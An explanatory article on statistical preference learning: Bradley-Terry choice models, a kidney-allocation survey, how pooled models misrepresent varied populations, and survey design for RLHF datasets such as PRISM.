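# Learning the preferences of a varied population: models that use the properties of people as well as of options

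## How preferences are learned from choices

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates what people value from the choices they make. A researcher offers people two or more options, records which one each person picks, and fits a model that scores the options by their properties. Transport planners have used such models to forecast how many commuters will take a new railway, and AI developers use them to train chatbots on people's judgements. The simplest models treat everyone as interchangeable. Others let the scores depend on the person as well as on the options, so they can represent a population whose members want different things.

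Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, and members of the public answer a survey about who should get it. The patients are the alternatives, and their properties, such as age and drinking habits, are attributes. The respondents' own properties, such as age and country, are traits. Age can therefore be an attribute or a trait, depending on whether it is a patient's or a respondent's.

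### Utility and the Bradley-Terry formula

A choice model gives each alternative a number, its utility, and a higher utility means that people prefer the alternative more. In the basic model utility is a weighted sum of attributes:

U_A = w₁x_A1 + w₂x_A2 + …

Here x_A1 might be 1 if patient A is young and 0 if not, and the weight w₁ is the amount that being young adds to an option's utility. No list of attributes covers everything that affects a person's choice on a given day, so the model adds a random part, e, to each utility. The person chooses A when U_A + e_A is larger than U_B + e_B. Economists call this a random utility model.

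To get from utilities to chances, the modeller has to assume a shape for the random part. If each e is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the chance of choosing A over B takes a simple form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. If the two utilities are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen. If A's utility is higher by 1, its chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95 percent. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways of arriving at the model. It starts from an equivalent form in which each alternative has a positive score p and the chance of choosing A is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Utility is then the logarithm of the score.

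The formula depends only on differences in utility. Adding 10 to every alternative changes no prediction, so the modeller fixes one score by convention, for instance by setting the favourite's to 1. The size of the weights also depends on the random part. The scientific background to Daniel McFadden's economics prize (Nobel Prize, 2018) gives a version of the formula with a multiplier on utility that shrinks as the spread of the random part grows. Small weights may therefore mean that people care little about an attribute, or that they care a good deal but their answers are noisy.

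Several people found the formula or something close to it. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar formula that uses the normal curve and usually gives very similar results. Ernst Zermelo published the formula itself in 1928, for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom, which implies that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. McFadden brought the approach into economics in the 1970s, with utilities that could depend on an option's cost and travel time and also on the traveller's age or income. He tested it on BART, a railway then under construction around San Francisco. His team forecast that BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15 percent.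 In 1975 it carried 6.2 percent. McFadden admitted in Access Magazine that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. Later models let the weights themselves vary from person to person. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, credit this change to work in 1980 by Boyd and Mellman and by Cardell and Dunbar. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, then built varying tastes into a model of twenty years of American car sales, using survey data on household income to help describe how buyers differ.

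### The kidney survey

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry model to a moral question in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie, and the researchers wanted to break those ties in line with people's moral judgements.

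The researchers first asked 100 people which properties of a patient should count. Eighty responses named age (which the instructions had given as an example), 53 named health-related behaviour such as diet or drug use, and 44 named general health. Having dependants was fourth, with 18. The researchers turned the top three into attributes with two values each, which gave eight possible patients. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. A new group of 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then chose between every pair of the eight. Each person made 28 choices, for 8,092 in all.

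The team fitted a pooled model to these answers, meaning one model for everybody that takes no account of who gave each answer. The last column below is the utility, which is the logarithm of the pooled score.

| Profile | Patient | Comparisons won | Pooled score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, drinks rarely, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 3 | 30, drinks rarely, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | −1.44 |
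| 2 | 30, drinks often, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | −2.27 |
| 5 | 70, drinks rarely, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| 4 | 30, drinks often, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | −3.33 |
| 7 | 70, drinks rarely, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | −3.73 |
| 6 | 70, drinks often, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | −4.48 |
| 8 | 70, drinks often, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | −5.89 |

This fit gave each profile its own score, so the utilities did not have to be a weighted sum of attributes, but they are fairly close to one. Across the four pairs of profiles that differ only in age, being 30 raises utility by 2.2 to 2.7. Rare drinking raises it by 1.8 to 2.3, and having no cancer raises it by 1.1 to 1.4. Respondents as a group therefore put more weight on drinking than on cancer, which is why profile 3 ranks above profile 2.

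Profiles 1 and 2 differ only in how much the patient drank. The model gives profile 1 a chance of 1.000 / (1.000 + 0.103) = 0.907 of getting the kidney. Putting the difference in their utilities, 2.27, through the formula also gives about 0.91. The model therefore predicts that, out of 289 respondents, about 262 would favour the light drinker and 27 the heavy one.

These are fitted figures, so they may differ from the actual count for that pair. Freedman and colleagues explain why with an invented example. Suppose 100 people compare three patients and choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply counts of 64, 71 and 59. Three scores fix only two independent ratios, so they can match all three percentages exactly only if the third percentage happens to be the one the other two imply.

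The fit does reproduce each profile's total number of wins. The model's chances for profile 1 against its seven rivals average 94.0 percent, the same as in the table. Once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the win totals contain all the information in the data about the scores, a property that Hamilton and colleagues include among their routes to the model. A pooled fit therefore makes no use of who gave which answer. Randomly reassigning the 289 answers to each question among the respondents would produce identical scores.

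### The other 9 percent

Some of the roughly 9 percent of respondents who would give the kidney to the heavy drinker may have clicked on the wrong patient by mistake, in a survey that took seven minutes on average. Others may have been unsure and would answer differently tomorrow. Still others may have different values. They might think of heavy drinking as an illness that deserves sympathy, or think that a patient's drinking should not count at all. Respondents with the latter view could not declare a tie, so they had to pick a patient arbitrarily.

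The people who built these models explained the randomness differently. Thurstone began with a single observer who compares the same two things many times and does not always give the same answer. He then extended the law to groups in which each person judges once, and thought this safe for practical purposes unless the judges were "split in some curious way", with some of them biased towards or against one feature of the thing they were judging. Heavy drinking looks like such a feature. McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined. According to the Nobel Prize background paper, the randomness in his account reflects what the analyst does not know about the people and the options. The 9 percent would be inconsistency within each respondent on Thurstone's original view, and a minority with reasons that nobody recorded on McFadden's. Either view can lead to the Bradley-Terry formula,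 so we cannot tell from a good fit which is right.

The figure of 0.907 is consistent with very different populations. In one hypothetical population, everybody has the same weights and a 9.3 percent chance of choosing the heavy drinker each time they are asked. In a second, 81.4 percent always choose the light drinker, and the other 18.6 percent think drinking is irrelevant and choose at random. In a third, 90.7 percent always choose the light drinker and 9.3 percent always choose the heavy one. A single round of questions would give the same expected result in all three. If everyone were asked again, however, about 17 percent of the first population would change their answer, about 9 percent of the second, and nobody in the third.

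Freedman and colleagues showed each pair to each respondent only once, so their survey does not allow this check. It allows a weaker one, because four of the 28 questions compared a light drinker with a heavy drinker of the same age and health. A respondent who chose the heavy drinker in all four probably did not do so by accident. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used this kind of pattern. She kept each respondent's 28 choices from the same survey together and fitted a distribution of weights across the population, where the earlier work had fitted one set. She then tried the result in a simulated exchange. Freedman reports that preferences varied greatly and that participants sometimes preferred profile 2 to profile 1. The first claim is plausible, but the second goes a little beyond the evidence if it rests only on single answers to that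 question, because a slip would look the same.

An exchange that breaks ties with the pooled scores will put profile 1 ahead of profile 2 every time the two compete. If the 27 dissenters meant what they chose, this rule overrides the same people on every such tie, but if they misclicked, it overrides nobody. When Freedman and colleagues simulated an exchange using those scores, patients with profile 1 found a match nearly twice as often as patients with profile 8. The researchers did not recommend using the scores in a real exchange, and wanted doctors, patients and other stakeholders involved first.

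### Two things one might want to learn

Disagreement in the data has two sources. Heterogeneity means lasting differences between people in their weights, and inconsistency means that one person answers the same question differently on different occasions. Freedman and colleagues recognise both, writing that moral judgements are "inconsistent within and across individuals", but their pooled model puts the two into the same random part.

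Whether that is a fault depends on the task. One task is to learn a group's preferences, meaning the share who would choose A over B and how that share changes with the attributes. Pooled models are designed for this. Anyone who only wants to predict the group's overall split on familiar options can often leave the 9 percent unexplained, much as McFadden's team predicted BART's total closely but misjudged how people would get to the stations.

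AI developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to a prompt, and the developers fit a model of "reward", another word for utility, to those choices. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high reward. In the standard version, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward depends on the prompt and the response but not on who compared the responses.

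The other task is to learn how preferences vary across a population: which sets of weights people hold, how common each set is, and perhaps which people hold them. Instead of one weight w₁ for a patient's youth, the model has a separate weight for each respondent. The modeller may relate these weights to recorded traits through interactions (terms that multiply a trait by an attribute) or infer them from each respondent's own answers. This requires far more data, because with 289 respondents and three attributes there are 867 personal weights to estimate, compared with three for the group.

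Berry and colleagues give a good reason to think the second task matters even to people interested only in totals. Suppose a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes have the same share of the car market, and the price of a BMW goes up. In a pooled model, where buyers differ only by a random part unrelated to the cars' attributes, the BMW's lost customers must move to the Yugo and the Mercedes in equal numbers, because switching depends only on the two cars' market shares. Real BMW customers tend to like large cars, so more of them would presumably buy the Mercedes. The pooled model can therefore match every market share before the price rise and still get the total sales of both cars wrong after it, since the buyers who switch are not a random sample of all buyers.

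## What one model learns from a mixed population

In the car example, the pooled model matched every market share and was wrong only when a price changed. But even when nothing changes, a pooled model may rank two options in the opposite order to their average utility if people differ in how strongly they prefer things. More data will not correct this error.

Suppose 70 percent of respondents favour patient A by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30 percent favour patient B by 4. By the Bradley-Terry formula, someone in the majority chooses A with a chance of 0.731, and someone in the minority with a chance of 0.018. The overall chance of choosing A is

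0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517

With enough answers, a pooled model will therefore put A ahead by 0.07 units. But the average difference in utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which puts B ahead by half a unit.

The mismatch arises because, in the formula, the chance of choosing the better option levels off near 1 as the difference in utility grows, so very strong preferences produce much the same choices as strong ones. If the minority favoured B by 40 units instead of 4, B's average lead in utility would grow from 0.5 to 11.3, but the share choosing A would fall only from 0.517 to 0.512.

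*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose advice they rely on.

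Average utility is a debatable standard, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Also, in the Bradley-Terry formula, favouring B by 4 units means only that a person chooses B 98 percent of the time, so someone with a firm but mild opinion would look the same as someone who cares intensely. Averaging utilities gives more weight to people who answer consistently, and treating consistency as strength of feeling requires a further assumption. Most researchers in this area make that assumption, partly because only weighted averages of utility are well defined.

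### Why the fitted ranking follows the Borda count

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model. In a Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Pooling people averages their choice probabilities, and the averages need not follow this rule. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example of two equally common types of people. One type has utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for three options, and the other has 1, 2 and 4. Together they choose the second option over the first at odds of 2.72, and the third over the second at odds of 4.15. Multiplying gives odds of 11.3 for the third over the first, but the true figure is 11.0. The difference is small, but no single set of scores can reproduce all three odds. *What Does Preference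 Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) therefore treats the share of people choosing each option in a pair as the thing to learn, and works out when a Bradley-Terry model can represent those shares.

Even when the model cannot match every share, the fit reproduces each alternative's total number of wins, as it did in the kidney survey, and these totals are enough to determine the ranking. An alternative's Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, is its average chance of being preferred to another alternative in the set. If the survey covers all pairs equally often and the model gives each alternative its own score, then at the best fit the model's average chance for each alternative equals its Borda count. That average chance rises with the alternative's fitted utility, so an alternative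 with a higher Borda count has a higher fitted utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for populations with hidden differences, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the kidney table, the comparisons won and the pooled scores put the eight patients in the same order.

The usual model with weights on attributes has fewer free parameters. Liu and colleagues describe fitting it as a logistic regression on differences in attributes. This balances wins attribute by attribute, so the model's ranking may differ somewhat from the Borda count.

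The Borda count is insensitive to strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when people choose without noise, an option's Borda count equals its average percentile in their individual rankings. An option that someone detests may therefore sit next to one they slightly dislike at the bottom of their ranking. The researchers also show that the Borda count and average utility put options in the same order if each person's departures from average utility are independent and identically distributed across options, with some mild restrictions on the distribution's shape. This condition usually fails when people weight attributes differently, because a respondent who is lenient towards one heavy drinker will probably be lenient towards all of them. The two orders may still agree when the condition fails, but they can differ even if a majority prefers the option with the higher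 average utility in every pair.

### Summaries of medium length

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equally common types of readers. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for people who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for people who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
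| Utility for people who like medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Among people who like long summaries, a medium summary beats a short one 73 percent of the time, because it is at least longer. The figure is also 73 percent among people who like medium summaries, but only 5 percent among people who like short ones. Averaged over the three groups, medium beats short 50.3 percent of the time. It beats long by the same margin, so the pooled model ranks medium first, although two thirds of the population would much rather have something else. The lead is only 0.013 units, and a survey of ordinary size could easily fail to detect it. But more data would not correct the ranking, even though short and long summaries are each a third of a unit better than medium ones on average. A test of fit would not reveal the error either,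 because these shares happen to obey the multiplication rule exactly, so the Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly.

The pooled ranking also depends on which alternatives the researcher includes. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the population gives response 1 a utility of 6 and response 2 a utility of 1, while the other half gives them 3 and 9. Response 2 has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins the direct comparison. The example then adds response 3, which is worth 2 to everybody and is nobody's favourite. Response 1 beats response 3 86 percent of the time, but response 2 beats it only 63 percent of the time, because half the population prefers response 3 to response 2. The Borda counts become 0.62 for response 1 and 0.55 for response 2, so the pooled ranking reverses. Each person obeys Luce's axiom, which says that other options do not affect the odds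 between two alternatives, but the pooled ranking violates it. This matters in RLHF because the responses compared are whichever ones the developers' models happened to generate.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys in the United States. They grouped respondents by political leaning, estimated each group's utility for each answer from the share who gave it, and computed Borda counts. They then checked whether the ranking could change if the answers were sampled for comparison in a different way, without leaving any out. The ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top answer could change for 136 of these. In half the cases where a change was possible, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough.

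One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda count put "not too likely" first, though each group ranked it second or third. Average utility put "not at all likely" first.

The exercise is somewhat artificial, because respondents picked one answer from a list and never compared pairs, and stating one's own plans is not quite the same as preferring an option. The figure of 306 also counts rankings that could change under some sampling scheme, not rankings that were wrong. Shirali and colleagues report that the Borda and average-utility rankings agreed in most cases, possibly because political groups often gave similar answers.

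### What anonymous answers cannot reveal

The Borda result concerns one way of fitting a model, but no method can in general recover average utility from the same data if the answers are anonymous and each person gives only one. The population above, split 70 to 30, produces 51.7 percent of answers for A. So does a united population in which everybody favours A by 0.07 units. The two datasets are statistically identical, so any method must give them the same ranking. Average utility is higher for B in the split population and for A in the united one, so the method must be wrong about one of them.

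Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for people who choose without noise. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any choice model in which chances vary smoothly with utility. One of their proofs dilutes the population with indifferent people. For example, we can multiply everyone's utilities in the split population by 100 and add indifferent people until the original members make up 1 percent of the total. Now 0.7 percent of people favour A by 100 units, 0.3 percent favour B by 400, and the rest choose at random. The average difference is still −0.5, but A's share of the answers is 50.2 percent. A larger multiplier, with proportionally more indifferent people, brings the answers arbitrarily close to coin flips. This works for any starting population, whichever option it favours on average, so a method that always found the right order would have to do so from almost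 pure noise.

Dilution requires a few people with enormous utilities, which may seem contrived. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, limit every utility to a fixed range. The impossibility then remains, but only for options whose average utilities are close.

Anonymous answers also don't show what kind of disagreement lies behind them, as with the 9 percent in the kidney survey. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that this matters in practice because a developer might want to average out wavering, personalise for groups with firm and opposite views, and ask a better question of people who had no preference but were forced to pick. The data can be the same in all three cases.

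### Linking two answers to one person

A researcher who knows which answers came from the same person can learn more, even without knowing who the person is. In the split population, two different people disagree about A and B 50 percent of the time, but one person who answers twice gives different answers only 29 percent of the time. In the united population, both figures are 50 percent. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement, provided that a person's two answers are independent draws. They are not independent if the person remembers the first answer and repeats it.

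Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to correct the pooled model. Write σ(x) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), d for one person's difference in utility between A and B, and m and V for the mean and variance of d across the population. The pooled model treats the share choosing A as σ(m), but the true share is the average of σ(d). Near m, the curve is approximately

σ(d) ≈ σ(m) + σ′(m)(d − m) + ½σ″(m)(d − m)²

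where σ′ is the slope of the curve and σ″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Averaged over people, the middle term vanishes, because departures from the mean cancel out. This leaves

share choosing A ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V

The last term is the correction. It requires V, which single anonymous answers cannot supply. Let p = σ(d) be one person's chance of choosing A. The chance that the same person chooses A twice, averaged over the population, is the average of p². Call it J₁. The chance of choosing A and then B is the average of p(1 − p), or J₂. Adding them gives the average of p, so the variance of p is J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)². Near m, a small change in d changes p by about σ′(m) times as much. The variance of p is therefore about σ′(m)² times V, and

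V ≈ [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(m)²

Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of answers, each pair given by one person to two different questions, and use it to predict J₁ and J₂. This method doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice.

They tested the correction in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three types of people with different favourites. The uncorrected method ranked a compromise in the middle highest, but average utility was highest near the favourites on either side. The correction shifted the highest rankings to the two sides, and making it stronger than recommended in theory brought the result even closer to the ideal.

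The correction works much less well for the split population. J₁ is 0.374 and J₂ is 0.143, so the variance of p is 0.107. With the true mean of −0.5, the formula for V gives 1.93, but the actual variance is 5.25. The correction then raises the estimated share from 0.378 to 0.433, which closes about 40 percent of the gap to the true share of 0.517. An analyst would not know the true mean and would have to solve for it. The equation has three solutions, −2.03, 0.12 and 1.91, and none is close to −0.5. The approximation assumes that people's utilities lie fairly near the mean, but in this population some people favour A by 1 and others favour B by 4.

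Two answers per person do not always contain enough information, so a better formula would not solve the problem. The table also includes a population where half the people favour A by 1.69 units and half favour B by 1.45 units.

| Population | Chance of choosing A | Chance that one person chooses A twice | Average utility of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United, all favour A by 0.07 | 0.517 | 0.267 | +0.07 |
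| Split 70 to 30 | 0.517 | 0.374 | −0.50 |
| Split 50 to 50 | 0.517 | 0.374 | +0.12 |

Linked pairs distinguish the united population from the others, but they cannot distinguish the two split populations, whose averages have opposite signs.

Aiyer and Shao calculate how many answers per person are enough. They write a person's difference in utility as an infinite sum:

d = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

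Each power of p is the chance that the person chooses A that many times in a row, so someone who answers five times provides estimates of the first five terms. In the population split 70 to 30, the average of the first four terms still favours A, and adding the fifth makes it slightly favour B. In general, each time the gap in average utility halves, each person must give a roughly constant number of extra answers, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. One of their methods varies the number of answers at random, so that most people give very few. In simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average, but some people still had to answer many times.

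Collecting even a few comparisons from each person may be hard. In January 2024 the public dataset of LM Arena, a website where visitors compare AI responses, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions another kind of richer feedback, three-way answers instead of two-way ones.

### Response times

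Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice takes. Their method needs only one choice from each anonymous person. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which represents a decision as a random walk. The walk starts at zero and drifts at a rate d, the difference in utility between A and B for that person. The person chooses A if the walk reaches +b first and B if it reaches −b first. Strong preferences therefore tend to produce quick decisions. If one ignores the times, the chance of choosing A is σ(2bd), which is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

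Response time provides information about the strength of a preference that the choice alone lacks. Echenique and colleagues derive a function that converts each response time into a number, large for fast answers and close to zero for slow ones. They make the number positive if the person chose A and negative if the person chose B. The expected value of this signed number equals the person's difference in utility between A and B, so averaging it across people gives an unbiased estimate of the average difference. The calculation requires b, which they estimate from the distribution of response times.

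The method also requires everyone to have the same b. A cautious person with strong preferences might take as long as a hasty person with weak ones, and the method would then misjudge both. The basic model also covers only the time spent deciding, but two long chatbot responses may take minutes to read and seconds to choose between. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for the time not spent deciding, but standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times, so nobody can check how serious this problem is.

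One test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Each person's weights on money and delay were fitted separately and then averaged, and the goal was to recover the direction of that average from anonymous subsamples. Accuracy was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. With response times, it reached 0.998 for samples of 5,000 choices. The pooled model, which did not use response times, levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Response times reduced the error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6, although the pooled model was already nearly right.

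### How much the pooled model gets wrong

Shirali and colleagues got a similar result with a language model, Llama-3-8B. They took prompts and pairs of responses from a public dataset and replaced the human judgements with simulated ones, so that they knew the true utilities. One type of simulated person liked long texts, another short ones, and a third medium ones. They trained a pooled reward model on about 160,000 pairs, each judged by one randomly chosen type. The model gave the higher score to the response with the higher average utility in 89.6 percent of new pairs.

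A different correction, which requires an answer from every type and uses only unanimous verdicts, raised this to 93.9 percent. If two people prefer A to B by d₁ and d₂ in utility, the odds that they agree on A rather than on B are exp(d₁ + d₂). The logarithm of these odds is the sum of their differences in utility, and for any number of people, dividing that sum by their number gives the average difference. But unanimity is rare in large or divided groups. A panel of seven people who favour A by 1 and three who favour B by 4 would agree about once in 10,000 rounds. When it did, it would choose B about 150 times as often as A, so the rare verdicts would be very informative. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method in a broad class that trains a chatbot directly on such answers must discard every disagreement to learn average utility.

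The researchers drew simulated answers repeatedly until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. The corrected method did better in each of five runs, by 1.9 to 6.6 percentage points. When they trained the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. Some of the gain may have come from cleaner data, since three people's unanimous answer is less noisy than one person's, and the experiment did not separate this effect from that of the correction.

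## Collecting answers and separating disagreement from inconsistency

Shirali and colleagues could question their simulated people as often as they liked. Real people cost money, get tired and change their answers, so a researcher has to plan a survey around the differences it is supposed to measure. The easiest step is to link each person's answers with an anonymous identifier, because without one nobody can tell lasting disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. The other design choices involve more of a trade-off.

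### Designing the survey

People are easiest to compare if they answer the same questions, as they did in the kidney survey. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests that someone might make to a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100. However, 150 requests cover only a small part of what people ask chatbots.

Most datasets for training chatbots have only one person judge each prompt. If one person likes a response about tax and another dislikes a response about abortion, the difference may come from the people, the topics or the responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Participants wrote some of the prompts, and the researchers chose others. At least ten people judged each of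 2,582 of the prompts.

A researcher can measure inconsistency by asking the same person the same question twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, recommend repeating the first question at the end of the survey with the left and right options swapped. They usually put four other questions in between, and none of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition. One extra question per person is enough to estimate a group's average inconsistency, but it gives little information about any individual.

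The attributes should also vary independently. If every young patient in the kidney survey had been a light drinker, no analysis could have separated the weight on youth from the weight on drinking. Freedman and colleagues avoided this by using all eight combinations of their three attributes. With more attributes there are too many combinations to use them all, so researchers usually choose the values at random, a design called a conjoint experiment.

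Chatbot responses are harder to control because nobody assembles them from a list of attributes. They may also be too similar to reveal what people want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but a survey cannot detect this difference if the model writes only secular replies.

Zhang and colleagues tested how common the problem is by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses that expressed contrasting values, such as traditional and secular ones, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English responses leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41 percent of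 people. On average, four responses drawn independently from one model included a traditional one 15 percent of the time. Asking for four responses representing diverse values in a single request raised the figure to 60 percent.

Zhang and colleagues used comparisons between responses to train models to favour each of four kinds of values. With independently drawn responses, the trained models expressed the intended values better than the original model about half the time, no better than chance. With the more varied responses, they did so about 70 to 90 percent of the time. An AI model made the choices and judged the results, so the test measures how much information the responses contain. Real people's choices would be noisier.

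People's traits are easy to record during a survey but often impossible to obtain afterwards. Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic traits, including education, politics and experience of abuse online, and 21 psychological measures, including scales for moral values and empathy. But a long questionnaire leaves participants less time to make choices, and a detailed profile makes them easier to identify.

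The remaining decision is whom to recruit. Researchers often use online marketplaces for paid tasks. Workers there are quick to find but may not resemble other people. In surveys with several sessions, the people who return for every session may also be unusually patient.

### The PRISM dataset

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, put more effort than most researchers into recruiting people and recording their traits. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to judge 21 language models. Each person first completed a survey about their experience with AI and their background, such as age, education, ethnicity and religion. They also described their values, wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy.

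The participants then had about six conversations each. The researchers asked participants for two on any subject, two about something important to their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Participants wrote an opening message, saw responses from up to four models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest, comparing two of its responses at each turn. The task took 70 minutes on average and produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses.

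The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Ratings can show how much better one response is than another, and a researcher can convert ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are noisier and harder to compare between people, because one person's 80 may be another person's 60.

For Britain and the United States, the researchers recruited samples of 300 that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They ran 33 studies in other countries, with quotas to keep Europeans and North Americans from dominating. Even so, everyone spoke English and worked on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated.

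Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the choice of sample matters. They had different panels of participants each pick the model the panel rated highest on average, then checked how well that model suited other people. Small panels were more likely than large ones to pick a model with lower average ratings in the wider population. Panels from a single group, such as men, tended to pick models that people outside the group liked less.

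The main weakness of PRISM is how little it contains about each person.

| Dataset | People | Typical number of answers per person | People answering the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney survey | 289 | 28 choices | 289 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 6 conversations with 19 comparisons | Usually 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 26 conversations with 67 comparisons | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |
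| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 ratings | 100 |

Suppose someone would choose a shorter response over a longer one 70 percent of the time. If we see only six such choices, there is a 26 percent chance that the person picks the shorter response at most half the time, and so appears to be indifferent to length or to prefer longer responses. With 26 choices, that chance falls to about 3 percent.

Participants in PRISM also chose their own topics, and their choices depended partly on who they were. For example, older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did. Old and young people's ratings may therefore differ because they discussed different topics. Sometimes several people asked nearly the same question, as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people in such groups still differed in which responses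 they preferred.

The survey answers do not make up for the small number of conversations, because the qualities participants called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. This may be because people do not know in advance what they will like, or because a given quality hardly varied between the responses they saw. But the identifiers let researchers collect more data from the same people, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 of the original participants again two years later for *PRISM-X*.

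### How often people contradict themselves

Suppose two people both think that the lighter drinker should get the kidney, and each departs from this usual answer 15 percent of the time. They agree when both give their usual answer or both depart from it:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

They therefore give the same answer only 74.5 percent of the time, even though their preferences are identical. Anyone who treated each conflicting answer as a difference in values would find a lot of disagreement that doesn't exist.

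The same calculation gives the chance that one person answers a question the same way twice. If τ is the rate of departures, then

agreement = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Clayton and colleagues use this formula in reverse to estimate τ from repeated questions. They reran eight published conjoint experiments, on topics such as political candidates and climate agreements, and found that people asked the same question again moments later repeated their answer 73 to 81 percent of the time. The average was 77 percent, which by the formula means that about 13 percent of answers were departures.

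Clayton and colleagues also found a way to estimate τ for old conjoint surveys that never repeated a question. People answer two questions the same way more often when the questions differ in fewer attributes. Clayton and colleagues fit a line to these rates of agreement and extend it to questions that differ in none. In all eight experiments, the estimate was close to the figure obtained by actually repeating questions.

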